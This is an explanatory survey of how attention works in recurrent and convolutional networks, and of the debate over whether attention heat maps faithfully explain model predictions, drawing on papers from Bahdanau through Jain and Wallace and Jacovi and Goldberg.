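# Attention weights as explanations in recurrent and convolutional models

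## How does attention work in recurrent and convolutional models?

Attention is a component of neural networks that process sequences, such as sentences or sound recordings. For each output, it assigns every input position a non-negative attention weight, and these weights sum to 1. The network combines its information about the positions in proportion to their weights. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) introduced attention for translation with a recurrent network, which processes a sentence one word after another. Researchers soon added it to convolutional networks, which process short, overlapping windows of words.

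Attention gives every word a weight, so anyone can shade the words of a sentence by weight and see where the weights are large. Some researchers began to treat these pictures as explanations of what a model had done, and others, especially from 2019 on, tested whether that was justified. The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, keeps attention and drops recurrence and convolution, but the older designs are still in use. *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* (2026) adds attention on top of a recurrent network to classify video game reviews, and claims that the result "improves interpretability during analysis". Judging such a claim requires some knowledge of how the model calculates its output from its input.

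### The fixed-length vector

Before attention, translation networks used an encoder to turn the source sentence into one vector (a list of numbers) and a decoder to produce the translation from that vector, word by word. The vector was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty, and Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that this was why the networks did badly on long sentences. In one of their examples, the English source concerns a doctor's right to admit patients, "based on his status as a health care worker at a hospital". The network without attention translated the first half correctly but ended with the French for "based on his state of health".

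Their solution was to keep one vector for each source word and give the decoder a new mixture of these vectors for each word of the translation. They trained both designs on English-French sentence pairs of up to 50 words and scored them with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100. The design with attention scored 26.75 and the older design 17.82. An attention network trained only on sentences of up to 30 words still reached 21.50. The new network also had a larger encoder that read the sentence in both directions, so attention may not account for the whole gap.

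### From scores to the next word

The encoder produces a vector h_j for each source word j. This is the word's hidden state; Bahdanau and colleagues call it an annotation. The decoder has a state of its own, s_i, which it updates with every word it produces. To produce target word i, the model first computes a score for each source position:

e_ij = a(s_(i-1), h_j)

Here a is a function that measures how well the decoder's previous state and the hidden state at position j fit together. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

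α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

The exponential makes every number positive, and the division makes the weights sum to 1. Only the gaps between scores matter. A score that is one point higher gives a weight about 2.7 times as large, and no weight ever reaches exactly zero. With these weights the model forms the context vector, a weighted sum of the hidden states:

c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

Finally, the decoder computes its new state from the old state, the previous target word and the context vector: s_i = f(s_(i-1), y_(i-1), c_i). It then uses the new state, the previous target word and the context vector to compute a probability for every word in its vocabulary.

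Training adjusts all of these parts together, solely to make the correct translations more probable. The training data doesn't label which source word corresponds to which target word, and the training objective doesn't measure whether the weights are informative to a human reader.

The model computes the attention weights for target word i before it chooses that word. In the model of Bahdanau and colleagues, the decoder uses the same context vector to compute probabilities for all 30,000 words in its vocabulary, so the weights would have been identical if it had chosen the runner-up. The weights alone therefore cannot explain why the decoder chose one word over another. They also don't measure how much the previous target word and the decoder's previous state influenced the choice.

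The function a comes in several forms. The original one is additive, a small neural network with learned matrices W and U and a learned vector v:

a(s, h) = v · tanh(W s + U h)

The tanh function squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Luong, Pham and Manning (2015), in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, compared this form with two simpler ones. The dot-product score, s · h, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The "general" score, s · W h, puts a learned matrix between them. They also used the decoder's current state, whereas the earlier model used the previous one. *Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation Using Recurrent Neural Networks and Transfer Learning* (2025) compared the three scores in a recurrent English-Igbo translator, and the dot product gave the highest BLEU and the shortest training time.

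In an unusual early variant of attention, Luong and colleagues computed the scores from the decoder's state alone, without comparing it with the source hidden states. The weights could therefore depend on the source's content only through what the decoder already carried. Adding this attention to their English-German system still raised its score from 14.0 to 16.8 BLEU, so weights can evidently be useful to a model even when they aren't computed directly from the words they fall on.

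### The alignment matrix

Each target word has its own row of weights, α_i1, α_i2 and so on, with one weight for each source word. Together the rows form the alignment matrix. A heat map shows this matrix, with larger weights drawn as brighter or darker cells, depending on the color scale. Each row sums to 1, but the columns need not, so one source word may get a large share of the weight in several rows, and another may get almost none in any row.

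The name comes from word alignment, an older task in translation that links each word of a translation to the source words it corresponds to. Li (2022), in *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning*, points out that the 2014 paper uses the word "attention" only three times and "alignment" more than twenty. Traditional alignments are hard, meaning that two words are either linked or not, while attention gives a soft alignment, with a fraction in every cell. The name suggests one way to read these matrices, in which the bright cell in a row marks the source word that the model was translating.

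Luong and colleagues also built local attention, which picks a position in the source and gives weight only to words in a window around it, ten words to either side in their experiments. In one version, they multiplied the weights by a bell curve centred on the chosen position. As they write the formula, these weights no longer sum to exactly 1.

### What a hidden state contains

The columns of an alignment matrix are labeled with words, but the attention weights multiply hidden states. How much a hidden state differs from the word it is labeled with depends on the encoder.

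A recurrent encoder updates a vector at each word of a sentence, so its state at word j can depend on every word up to j. The encoder of Bahdanau and colleagues reads the sentence once in each direction and joins the two states at each position into one hidden state of 2,000 numbers. The first half can depend on everything before the word and the second half on everything after it. Most of the classifiers that researchers later tested use a BiLSTM, a two-directional encoder whose hidden states can also depend on words on both sides. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with gates that help it retain information over long distances.

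When a BiLSTM processes the sentence "The film was not good", the hidden states at "film" and "good" can both carry information about "not". A heat map can therefore show the same large weight on "good" whether the context vector received "good", "not good", or a summary of the whole sentence that the encoder stored at that position. Bahdanau and colleagues expected each hidden state to centre on its own word because recurrent networks tend to represent nearby words better than distant ones, but the architecture does not enforce this.

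Convolution limits how many words each vector can depend on. A convolutional layer of width k computes the vector at each position from k neighbouring positions in the layer below. With a width of 3, the first layer's vector at position 5 depends on words 4 to 6, and the second layer's on words 3 to 7. A stack of L layers of width k depends on L(k−1)+1 words, so six layers of width 5 cover 25 words. Yin, Schütze and colleagues (2015), in *ABCNN*, saw this limit as an advantage, because matching the question "how much" with the answer "$161.5 million" requires the two phrases and hardly requires the sentences around them.

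The limit is generous in a deep network. Gehring, Auli and colleagues (2017), in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning*, built a translation model without any recurrence, and in many of their experiments its encoder had 13 layers of width 3, which makes a window of 27 words. In a sentence of 20 words, the hidden state of the tenth word can then depend on all twenty, and that of the first word on the first fourteen. A convolutional encoder is properly local only when it is shallow. (The window is also an upper bound, since the layers have gates that can shut out part of it.)

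### Attention in convolutional models

Gehring and colleagues' convolutional model uses the same softmax and weighted sum as the recurrent models, but two changes affect how its weights can be interpreted.

The first is that every decoder layer has its own attention. Each layer adds its context vector to its own output and passes the sum to the next layer, which computes new dot-product scores from it. A decoder with five layers therefore has five alignment matrices for one translation, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones. The extra matrices improve translation somewhat. The model scored 21.63 BLEU with attention in all five layers, 21.26 with attention in the first layer only, and 20.24 with attention in the fifth layer only. The paper averages the five matrices to find the source word behind an unknown word in the output. This is a reasonable convenience, but the average is not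 part of the model's own computation.

The second change concerns the vectors in the sum. Gehring and colleagues add the input embedding e_j (the vector that stands for the word itself, plus one for its position) to the encoder's output z_j:

c_i = Σ_j a_ij (z_j + e_j)

They included e_j because it supplies information about one particular word, while z_j may represent a large stretch of context. A large weight on a word therefore guarantees that some information about the word itself enters the context vector, whereas in a BiLSTM this is only likely. Information about the surrounding words still enters through z_j.

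Some convolutional models have a matrix that looks like an alignment matrix but holds similarity scores. Yin and colleagues built networks that compare two sentences, for example to decide whether one paraphrases the other. Each cell of their attention matrix is 1/(1+d), where d is the distance between a vector from one sentence and a vector from the other. Identical vectors get 1, vectors at distance 1 get 0.5, and vectors at distance 3 get 0.25. There is no softmax, so these values are not shares of a fixed total, and a row containing these three sums to 1.75. A bright cell therefore means only that two pieces of text have similar vectors. One version of the network sums each row and column to get a weight for each short phrase, so a phrase with higher similarities gets more weight when the network pools the phrase vectors. Another version multiplies the matrix by learned matrices and feeds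 the result into the convolution as an additional input.

### A weight and a contribution

Most of the later tests used classifiers, which are simpler than translators because they give one output per text and so have a single row of weights. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes the usual design. An encoder produces the hidden states, their weighted sum c = Σ α_j h_j represents the text, and a linear layer followed by a softmax turns c into class probabilities. Classifiers have no decoder state to compare with the hidden states, so many compute each word's score from its hidden state alone.

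The way that score is calculated can itself shape a heat map. The Steam classifier in *Enhancing Game Review Sentiment Classification on Steam Platform with Attention-Based BiLSTM* uses the tanh of a linear layer directly as its score. If the layer outputs one number per word, as the softmax formula implies, every score lies between −1 and 1, so no word can have more than about 7.4 times the weight of another. In a 100-word review, the largest possible weight is then about 0.07, even if a single word determines the sentiment.

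Suppose a text has three words with attention scores 2, 1 and 0. The linear layer has a vector w for the positive class, and the class score is w · c. Because the layer is linear, this score splits exactly into one part per word: α_1 (w · h_1) + α_2 (w · h_2) + α_3 (w · h_3). Let the three products w · h_j be 0.1, 3 and −1. Each product is the amount its hidden state would contribute to the class score if it had all the attention weight.

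| | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Exponential of the score | 7.389 | 2.718 | 1.000 | 11.107 |
| Attention weight | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.000 |
| Product w · h_j | 0.1 | 3 | −1 | |
| Contribution (weight × product) | 0.067 | 0.734 | −0.090 | 0.711 |

The first word supplies less than a tenth of the class score, but a heat map would show it as by far the most important because it has two thirds of the attention weight. Nearly all of the score comes from the second word. The third word lowers the score for the positive class, which attention weights can't show because they are never negative.

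The first word, which gets the most attention, still affects the output here, mainly by reducing the second word's contribution. This happens because the weights must sum to 1, so a larger weight on one word leaves less for the others. Setting the first word's weight to zero and scaling up the other two proportionally would raise the class score from 0.711 to about 1.92. A reader would be unlikely to guess this from the heat map.

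The numbers are invented, but the gap they illustrate also occurs in real models. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured it in BERT, a transformer, where attention is also a weighted sum of vectors. BERT puts very large weights on the marker that separates two passages of text. The vectors at that marker were short and tended to be shorter when the weight was larger (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the two largely cancelled out. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector instead of the weight alone.

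Length leaves out a vector's direction, and direction is the reason the third word in the example counts against the class. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) include direction by multiplying the attention weight by the length of the word's vector relative to the length of the sum, and by the cosine of the angle between the two. The results sum to 1 over the input, and a word whose vector points against the sum gets a negative value. In four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, they removed the tokens (words or pieces of words) that each measure ranked highest or lowest and recorded how much the models' predictions suffered. Raw attention weights were the worst at identifying which tokens mattered. These models are transformers, so the gap may be a different size in a BiLSTM, but the algebra holds for any weighted sum of vectors.

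A token can contribute to the context vector without contributing much to the output. *An Explainable DistilBERT-BiLSTM-Attention Framework for Binary and Multi-Class Hate Speech Detection* (2026) states that tokens with higher attention weights "contribute more to the final representation". This is true of the context vector if the hidden states have similar lengths and directions, but it may still be false of the prediction. For instance, the first word in the example could have a long vector at nearly a right angle to w, in which case it would dominate the context vector and add almost nothing to the class score.

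In a classifier with a linear output layer, anyone with access to the model can compute the contributions to the class score exactly. This isn't possible in the translation models, because their context vector passes through gates and other nonlinear functions together with the decoder's state and the previous word, so the effect of one source word depends on all the rest. To measure that effect, a researcher has to change something in the model or its input and see how the output changes.

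## What have researchers read from attention weights?

Bahdanau and colleagues drew four of their alignment matrices as heat maps, each for one English sentence and the French translation their network produced. The English words run along the horizontal axis and the French words down the vertical axis, and the cells range from black for a weight of 0 to white for a weight of 1. The researchers describe one sentence as arbitrary, and they picked the other three at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no words outside the network's vocabulary.

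### Four English-French matrices

In each matrix the large weights lie mostly along the diagonal, as expected for languages with similar word order. One exception is the phrase "European Economic Area", whose words come in the reverse order in French ("zone économique européenne"). The row for "zone" has its largest weight on "Area", and the next two rows have theirs on "Economic" and then "European". Weights that only advanced from left to right would not show this reversal, so the matrix is fair evidence that the weights track which words correspond.

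Bahdanau and colleagues also use the weights to explain how their model translated "the man" as "l'homme". French has several words for "the" (le, la, les and l'), and the right one depends on the noun. A hard alignment would link "l'" to "the" alone, which isn't enough to determine the right word. In the matrix, the row for "l'" has weight on both "the" and "man". They conclude that soft alignment solves the problem by letting the model use both words.

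This is a causal claim, and the matrix can't show whether it is true. The hidden state at "the" can already carry information about "man", so the decoder might have chosen "l'" correctly with no weight on "man". Testing the claim would require removing that weight and checking whether "l'" changes, which Bahdanau and colleagues did not do.

"Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" describes an attention weight both as the probability that a French word is a translation of a given English word and as a value that "reflects the importance" of that English word's hidden state in producing the French one. An English word can fit the first description without fitting the second. In "il y a", the French for "there is", the final "a" is almost certain once the decoder has produced "il y", so an English word may correspond to "a" without having much effect on the decoder's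 choice of it.

The evidence for both descriptions is four plots, which Bahdanau and colleagues judged by eye. They report that the alignments "agree well with our intuition". They chose three of the sentences at random, which guards against picking flattering examples, but all three are short, and the paper's main result concerns long sentences. Other researchers later compared attention matrices like these with word alignments that people had made.

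Researchers have since used heat maps to describe where a model "looked" (the usual shorthand for where the large weights fell), to find the cause of its errors, and to explain why it gave a particular output. The reading of "European Economic Area" is a description and would be accurate even if the weights had made no difference to the translation, whereas the reading of "l'homme" gives a reason and is correct only if they did make a difference.

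### New tasks and new axes

Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues (2015), in *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention*, applied attention to pairs of English sentences, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. Their network predicts whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. One LSTM processes the premise and another the hypothesis. In the simpler of two designs, the network computes a single row of weights over the premise after it has processed the whole hypothesis. In the "word-by-word" design, it computes a new row for each word of the hypothesis, so the weights form a grid with the premise on one axis and the hypothesis on the other. The weights pair "trashcan" with "garbage can", and "kids" with "boy" and "girl".

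This matrix resembles a translation matrix, except that both axes are input text. The output is one of three labels, and only the row for the last word of the hypothesis feeds into it directly. Earlier rows affect the label through a running summary that the network transforms again at every word, so a bright cell near the start of the hypothesis may have little influence on the label.

The attention maps in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues, 2015) cover whole news articles. The networks are given an article and a question, which is a one-sentence summary of the article with a name missing, and they fill in the name. Hermann and colleagues replaced every name with a code such as ent23 so that the networks could not answer from general knowledge. The Attentive Reader computes a single weight for each word of the article, so its map is the article's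 text with each word shaded by its weight. The Impatient Reader recomputes the weights at every word of the question, so its map has the question as a second axis. In their example, its weights are scattered at first and settle on the right name only after the network has processed enough of the question.

Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015), in *Show, Attend and Tell*, applied attention to photographs instead of text. A convolutional encoder produces 196 vectors, one for each cell of a 14-by-14 grid over the photo, and a recurrent decoder writes a caption. Each word of the caption has its own map of attention weights, with the photo's width and height as axes. Xu and colleagues enlarged the maps sixteen times and blurred them, so the smooth bright patches in the published pictures look more precise than the underlying weights. Each vector also depends on an area of the photo larger than its own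 cell.

Xu and colleagues scored the captions with standard measures but judged the maps by eye, and found that the maps "correspond very strongly with human intuition". The maps partly reflect training and design choices. A penalty during training pushed each cell's total weight over the caption towards 1, which encourages the weights to cover every part of the photo. The network also multiplies the context vector for each word by a number β between 0 and 1. When β is close to zero, the context vector contributes almost nothing, but the weights still sum to 1 and the map still has a bright region. They noticed that adding β made the weights fall more on objects.

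### Maps from convolutional models

Yin and colleagues published three maps for a single pair of sentences. One sentence describes people walking outside a building that has several murals on it, and the other describes several people in front of a colorful building. Each map's rows come from one sentence and its columns from the other. The rows and columns stand for single words in the first map, three-word phrases in the second and five-word phrases in the third. Yin and colleagues point out that words with a counterpart in the other sentence have high values, while "walking" and "murals" have low ones. In the three-word map, "it" at the end of one sentence matches "building" at the end of the other, which they take as a sign that the network can detect when two expressions refer to the same thing.

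The cells in these maps hold similarity scores. The single-word map shows very little about the trained network, because Yin and colleagues used ready-made word vectors and kept them fixed, so training did not change the similarities between single words. The match between "it" and "building" may simply come from padding. Where a phrase runs past the end of a sentence, the network fills the empty places with zeros. The last phrase of each sentence is therefore one word and two zeros, which alone may make the two phrase vectors similar.

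In the convolutional translation model of Gehring and colleagues, each layer has a matrix of attention weights with the translation on one axis and the source sentence on the other. They plotted the weights of a deep decoder and concluded only that different layers attend to different parts of the source. They also used the averaged weights to replace unknown words in the translation. They found the corresponding source word from the weights, then looked it up in a bilingual dictionary, or copied it if the dictionary had no entry. This works as long as the weights point to the corresponding word, even if they don't explain the model's output.

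### Finding errors

Xu and colleagues thought their maps were especially helpful when a caption was wrong. One caption, "A woman holding a clock in her hand", came from a version of their network that takes a weighted sum of grid cells. A second version, which samples one cell at a time, produced "donut" for what is evidently the same photo. If the bright region for "clock" lies on the thing in the woman's hand, a reader can at least rule out a clock on the wall behind her. As with translation, though, the map can't show why the network produced "clock" rather than "donut". Another caption reads "A man wearing a hat and a hat on a skateboard". That error may come from how the decoder handles language and have little to do with the photo, but a map of the photo would not show whether this is so.

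Hermann and colleagues discussed four wrong answers of the Attentive Reader alongside its heat maps. Two of the questions asked for a place when several places fitted. In one, a car bomb had gone off in a city, and the network named the province. Another article called the same woman both Kate Middleton and the Duchess of Cambridge. The software that assigned the codes gave her two, and the network picked the wrong one. These three errors can be diagnosed without attention weights, from the article, the question, the correct answer and the network's answer. Only the fourth diagnosis draws on the heat map. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the network picked up the word "claims" next to the wrong name, perhaps because the question was so short.

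Rocktäschel and colleagues saw in an attention map that when the two sentences were unrelated, the weights fell on function words such as "the" and "of". They inferred that the label probably depended mainly on the final state of the second LSTM, which reaches the output without passing through attention.

Researchers can also look for errors without attention. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased one word at a time and recorded how the probability of the correct label changed. The sentence "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" is strong praise, and a BiLSTM classified it better without the word "bonehead". An attention map could not have shown that the word was pushing the network towards the wrong answer, because it has no negative weights.

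### From a map to a reason

In their abstract, Rocktäschel and colleagues say that their analysis of the attention weights demonstrates reasoning about pairs of words and phrases. But later in the paper they warn that "interpretations based on attention weights have to be taken with care", because the second LSTM can get information about the premise without attention. It starts from the final memory of the first LSTM, so its own final state can carry that information. The network performed well without attention, reaching 80.9% accuracy, compared with 83.5% with word-by-word attention.

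They also picked their examples by hand from ten random ones for each design. In these examples, the large weights fall on the relevant words both where the sentences agree ("camel" and "animal") and where they conflict ("pink" and "blue"). The maps may well show which words the network compared, but a reader could not tell from the weights alone whether it had predicted entailment or contradiction.

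Hermann and colleagues came closer to testing whether attention mattered by training the Uniform Reader, a version of the Attentive Reader that gives every word of the article the same weight. Its accuracy on the CNN articles was 39.4%, against 63.0% with ordinary attention and 39.3% for always choosing the most frequent name that doesn't appear in the question. This is good evidence that the network needs unequal weights, but it doesn't establish that the most heavily weighted words in a particular article led to the network's answer.

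Hermann and colleagues based this on two correctly answered examples, which they chose because the articles were short. In one, a sailor died in a parachute accident, and the question asks for the name of the "deceased sailor" whom officials had identified. They argue that a confident answer requires the network to connect "killed" with "deceased" and to work out who "he" is. This argument is more about the question than the weights. The article also says "he was identified" shortly before the name, which is nearly the wording of the question, so a network could do well by choosing a name close to matching words. Hermann and colleagues accept that the network makes some use of such cues, but point out that the vector at each word contains information from far away in the article.

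In text classifiers, a heat map is even easier to read as an explanation, because there is only one output to explain. An influential design was the hierarchical attention network of Yang and colleagues (2016). *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) describes the network as applying attention first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. A map of its weights shows the document with one shading for words and another for sentences. *"Attention" for Detecting Unreliable News in the Information Age* (2017), which adapts the design to news articles, says that such maps show how important words and sentences are to the task and give "insights about decision making process", unlike methods that act as black boxes.

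The word weights in such a map are easy to misread because they sum to 1 within each sentence, so even a low-weight sentence can have a very bright word. Multiplying word weight by sentence weight gives a word's combined share. A word weighted 0.6 in a sentence weighted 0.05 has a share of 0.03, while a word weighted only 0.2 in a sentence weighted 0.7 has a share of 0.14. Even the combined share is a rough guide. According to *An Introductory Survey on Attention Mechanisms in NLP Problems* (2018), a second recurrent encoder processes the sentence vectors before the network weights them, so each vector can carry information from other sentences.

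The most persuasive heat maps came from sentiment classifiers. *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (2017) concludes from heat maps of Yelp reviews that the model mostly captures key factors behind the sentiment. In one review, the weight is concentrated on "so much fun", while "highly recommend" and "amazing food" get little. A reader might have expected "highly recommend" to be at least as good a sign of a high rating, and a map with the weights reversed would have supported the same conclusion.

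*Improving Review Representations with User Attention and Product Attention for Sentiment Classification* (2018) describes a network with two sets of weights over the same words, one meant to reflect the reviewer's preferences and the other the product's qualities. In "we love the ambiance and how cool this place is", the word with the highest weight is "love" in the reviewer set and "cool" in the product set. The paper presents this and a few other reviews as demonstrating that the model captures both. But "cool" also expresses the reviewer's taste, so the opposite result would have been easy to explain too. Neither paper specifies in advance which pattern of weights would count against its interpretation.

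### "An important way to explain"

Jain and Wallace (2019) later set out to test the common view behind this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. They summarized that view by quoting Li and colleagues: "Attention provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". They left out the rest of the sentence, which limited the claim to "at least" those tasks in which a model aligns inputs with outputs, such as translation and summarization.

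The omission matters because they tested text classification, question answering and the comparison of sentence pairs. These tasks output a single label or answer, so there is no series of output words to align with the input. Li and colleagues had made no claim about such tasks and offered erasure as a method for tasks that attention doesn't model well.

Researchers did hold the view that Jain and Wallace attacked, however. Jain and Wallace list six papers that claim attention makes a model interpretable, including the one by Xu and colleagues, and admit that one of the two of them had made a similar claim himself. They also say that work on translation does not usually emphasize interpretability. But Li and colleagues thought attention explained more in translation than in other tasks, and it was also in work on translation that Bahdanau and colleagues had first called the weights a measure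 of importance.

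## What would make attention weights an explanation?

Set out as an argument, the step from a heat map to a reason looks like this:

1. The model computes its output from the weighted sum of the hidden states.
2. A larger weight gives a position more influence over the output.
3. Each position stands for the word that labels it.
4. So the words with the largest weights are why the model gave its output.

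"Explanation" has a narrow meaning here. Bastings and Filippova (2020) point out in *The elephant in the interpretability room* that the studies that started the debate, including Jain and Wallace's, examine whether attention picks out the input words that mattered most to a prediction. They add that even a correct list of such words would explain only so much, since it is hardly possible to understand fully why a deep network produced an output from its input alone. Attention weights may not even identify those words correctly.

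### What each step needs

In the simplest classifiers, the output comes from the weighted sum because nothing else reaches the output layer. In other designs, information can bypass the weighted sum through, for example, a translation decoder's own state or the second LSTM of Rocktäschel and colleagues. Even where the weighted sum is the only route, the model may not need unequal weights, because a plain average of the hidden states might work just as well. This can be tested by training a second model with equal weights, as Hermann and colleagues did with their Uniform Reader. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, made this the first of their tests, arguing that there is no point in explaining an output with weights the model can do without.

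A larger weight means more influence only if the hidden states are similar in length and in how they affect the output, which they were not in the invented three-word example. Erasure at the attention layer tests this inference. A researcher sets one weight to zero, rescales the others to sum to 1, and recomputes the output. If erasing the largest weight changes the output less than erasing a small one, the inference fails for that input.

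This kind of erasure leaves the hidden states unchanged, so it tests positions rather than words. To find out whether the hidden state at a position represents the word there, a researcher has to change the input, either by deleting the word (leave-one-out importance) or by altering it very slightly (gradient importance). The change then passes through the encoder, the attention and the output layer.

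Erasing a word's hidden state and deleting the word itself can give opposite results. A BiLSTM might store a summary of "The film was not good." in the hidden state at the full stop. Erasing that state at the attention layer would then change the output a great deal, while deleting the full stop from the sentence might change nothing. A large attention weight on the full stop would reflect the importance of the hidden state, but not of the full stop itself. A poor match between attention weights and gradient importance is therefore hard to interpret on its own, because the weights may not reflect the importance of the hidden states, or the hidden states may not represent the words at their positions.

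Treating influential words as the reason for an output requires one more assumption, that some parts of the input matter more than others and each part contributes independently of the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call this the linearity assumption in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. A heat map needs something like this assumption because it gives each word a single number. It can't show that in "not good", the contribution of "good" depends on "not". Jacovi and Goldberg note that parts of the literature rely on the assumption, but they don't endorse it.

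The most debated test replaces the model's attention weights with different ones. If the output stays the same, it is hard to argue that the model produced it because of the original weights.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what led the model to its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers often conflate the two. Suppose a review classifier has learned to count exclamation marks. A heat map that highlights "delicious" would be plausible but unfaithful. Highlighting the exclamation marks would be faithful, but most readers would assume the heat map was wrong.

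AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020) gives the example of a system whose explanation for its prediction is that the god of thunder is angry. Few people would accept this explanation, but if the system's predictions really did rest on mythology, its designer would need to know, and a more plausible explanation would hide the fault.

A plausible explanation that isn't faithful can do damage. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who is shown a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it, and who believes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge would act on it with confidence.

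Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained several kinds of classifier, including BiLSTMs, on gender-biased data in which words such as pronouns helped to predict the label. During training, they penalized the models for attending to those words. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) report in *Is Attention Explanation?* that the models kept using the pronouns but the attention maps no longer showed this, which led users to believe that the models were unbiased.

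Not every user needs an explanation to be both faithful and plausible. Bastings and Filippova argue that a developer who wants to understand or repair a model needs faithfulness above all, and that plausibility matters less because the model may not work as a person would expect. They allow that attention could still be a useful explanation for another user with a different goal. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats usefulness as a third property and warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process.

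### Why approval can't show faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg reject testing faithfulness by asking people whether a heat map is right, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. People can only judge whether the highlighted words are ones they would have relied on themselves. Comparing a map with words that people marked in advance has the same flaw, and it is especially misleading when the model makes a mistake, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer may well look wrong.

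A false explanation can help people do their work, so usefulness is not enough either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical heat map that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is incorrect. Users would make better decisions because they would learn to trust the model when the map looks sensible and doubt it when the map looks silly. Yet every map would be false, since the highlighted words and punctuation would have nothing to do with the output. The example is extreme, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right would have some of the same effect.

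The argument has one limit. Researchers can sometimes build a model so that they know what it depends on, as Pruthi and colleagues did with pronouns, and they can then say that a map is unfaithful. They know this from how they built the model, not from how the map looks.

Some researchers had regarded attention as "inherently interpretable", meaning that the explanation is built into the model and doesn't have to be extracted by a separate method. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that this claim has to be tested, and that attention must pass the same tests as explanations produced by separate methods.

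They also think those tests should measure how faithful an explanation is, instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. An explanation is far simpler than the computation it summarizes, so it must lose information, and for some inputs the lost information will matter. A determined critic can therefore find a counterexample to almost any method. They predict that yes-or-no tests will keep returning "not faithful", whatever the method.

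Jacovi and Goldberg suggest two ways to judge faithfulness by degree. One is to compare models and tasks, since attention might be faithful enough for movie reviews but not for question answering. The other is to find the particular inputs, or groups of similar inputs, for which an explanation can be trusted. This is sensible, but they leave open how to measure the degree and how much faithfulness is enough, and different measures of faithfulness do not always agree. The threshold presumably also depends on the use, since an attention map that points to the right words nine times out of ten may be good enough for debugging but far too unreliable for a court.

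### An explanation or the only one

Jain and Wallace argued that if very different weights would have given the same output, the model's own weights can't be the explanation for that output. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation".

Alternative weights are easy to find. In the three-word example, weights of 0, 0.428 and 0.572 give the same class score as the model's own, even though they put no weight on the word that had the most attention. Alternative weights for n words have to satisfy only two equations, one that makes them sum to 1 and one that fixes the class score, so n−2 of them can vary freely as long as none becomes negative. The movie reviews in one of Jain and Wallace's datasets average 179 tokens, so a typical review allows a very wide range of alternatives. This range follows from the form of the classifier, and would exist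 even if the model's own weights accurately showed which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore find it unsurprising that Jain and Wallace found such weights when they were free to pick new ones for each text.

Whether the alternatives are a problem depends on what "explanation" means, and Wiegreffe and Pinter use three earlier writers to distinguish its meanings. They take the idea of transparency from Lipton, one form of which requires that part of a model correspond to something a person can understand. Attention weights are partly transparent in this sense, because a weighting of hidden states is easy to understand. Rudin, in their account, defines explainability as a plausible reconstruction of a decision that need not be faithful. Riedl compares such explanations to the way people justify their past actions, with a reasonable story that may not match what happened in their brains.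 Under Rudin's and Riedl's definitions, several explanations can coexist, and the right test is to ask people whether they find them convincing, which Jain and Wallace did not do.

But Jain and Wallace wanted a stricter kind of explanation, one that shows how far each word is responsible for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge this and place it closer to a more demanding form of Lipton's transparency and to what Rudin calls interpretability, both of which involve understanding the model as a whole. They accept that exclusivity is a reasonable demand for this purpose. If a model can produce many different sets of weights for the same prediction, its weights don't reveal how it gets from input to output. They still object that Jain and Wallace had shown only that an experimenter could produce such weights, so they trained new models to see whether a model could learn to produce them.

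The appeal to Rudin and Riedl therefore supports heat maps only as accounts that people find reasonable, but someone who uses a heat map to look for bias or find a bug wants to know what the model did.

The distinction between an explanation and the only explanation still holds, even for causes. If a traveler arrived by train, the train brought her, even if she would otherwise have come by bus. Similarly, the model's own weights can be part of how it produced the output even if other weights would have led to the same output. The alternatives count against the stronger claim that the output depended on those particular words having the largest weights.

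Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions about reasoning. Jain and Wallace's test assumes that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only when its reasoning is similar, so the explanations should be similar too. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg leave open whether either assumption is true. The second seems doubtful. One classifier could count exclamation marks and another could look for adjectives, and the two might agree on every review in a test set. Their heat maps would differ, and both could be faithful.

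### Can an experimenter change attention alone?

In *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) raise the more basic objection that no experiment on attention weights can yield a causal explanation. They rely on the philosopher James Woodward's account, in which a causal explanation must let people work out what would have happened if things had been different. The evidence comes from "surgical" interventions, in which someone changes one variable, keeps other relevant variables fixed, and observes the effect.

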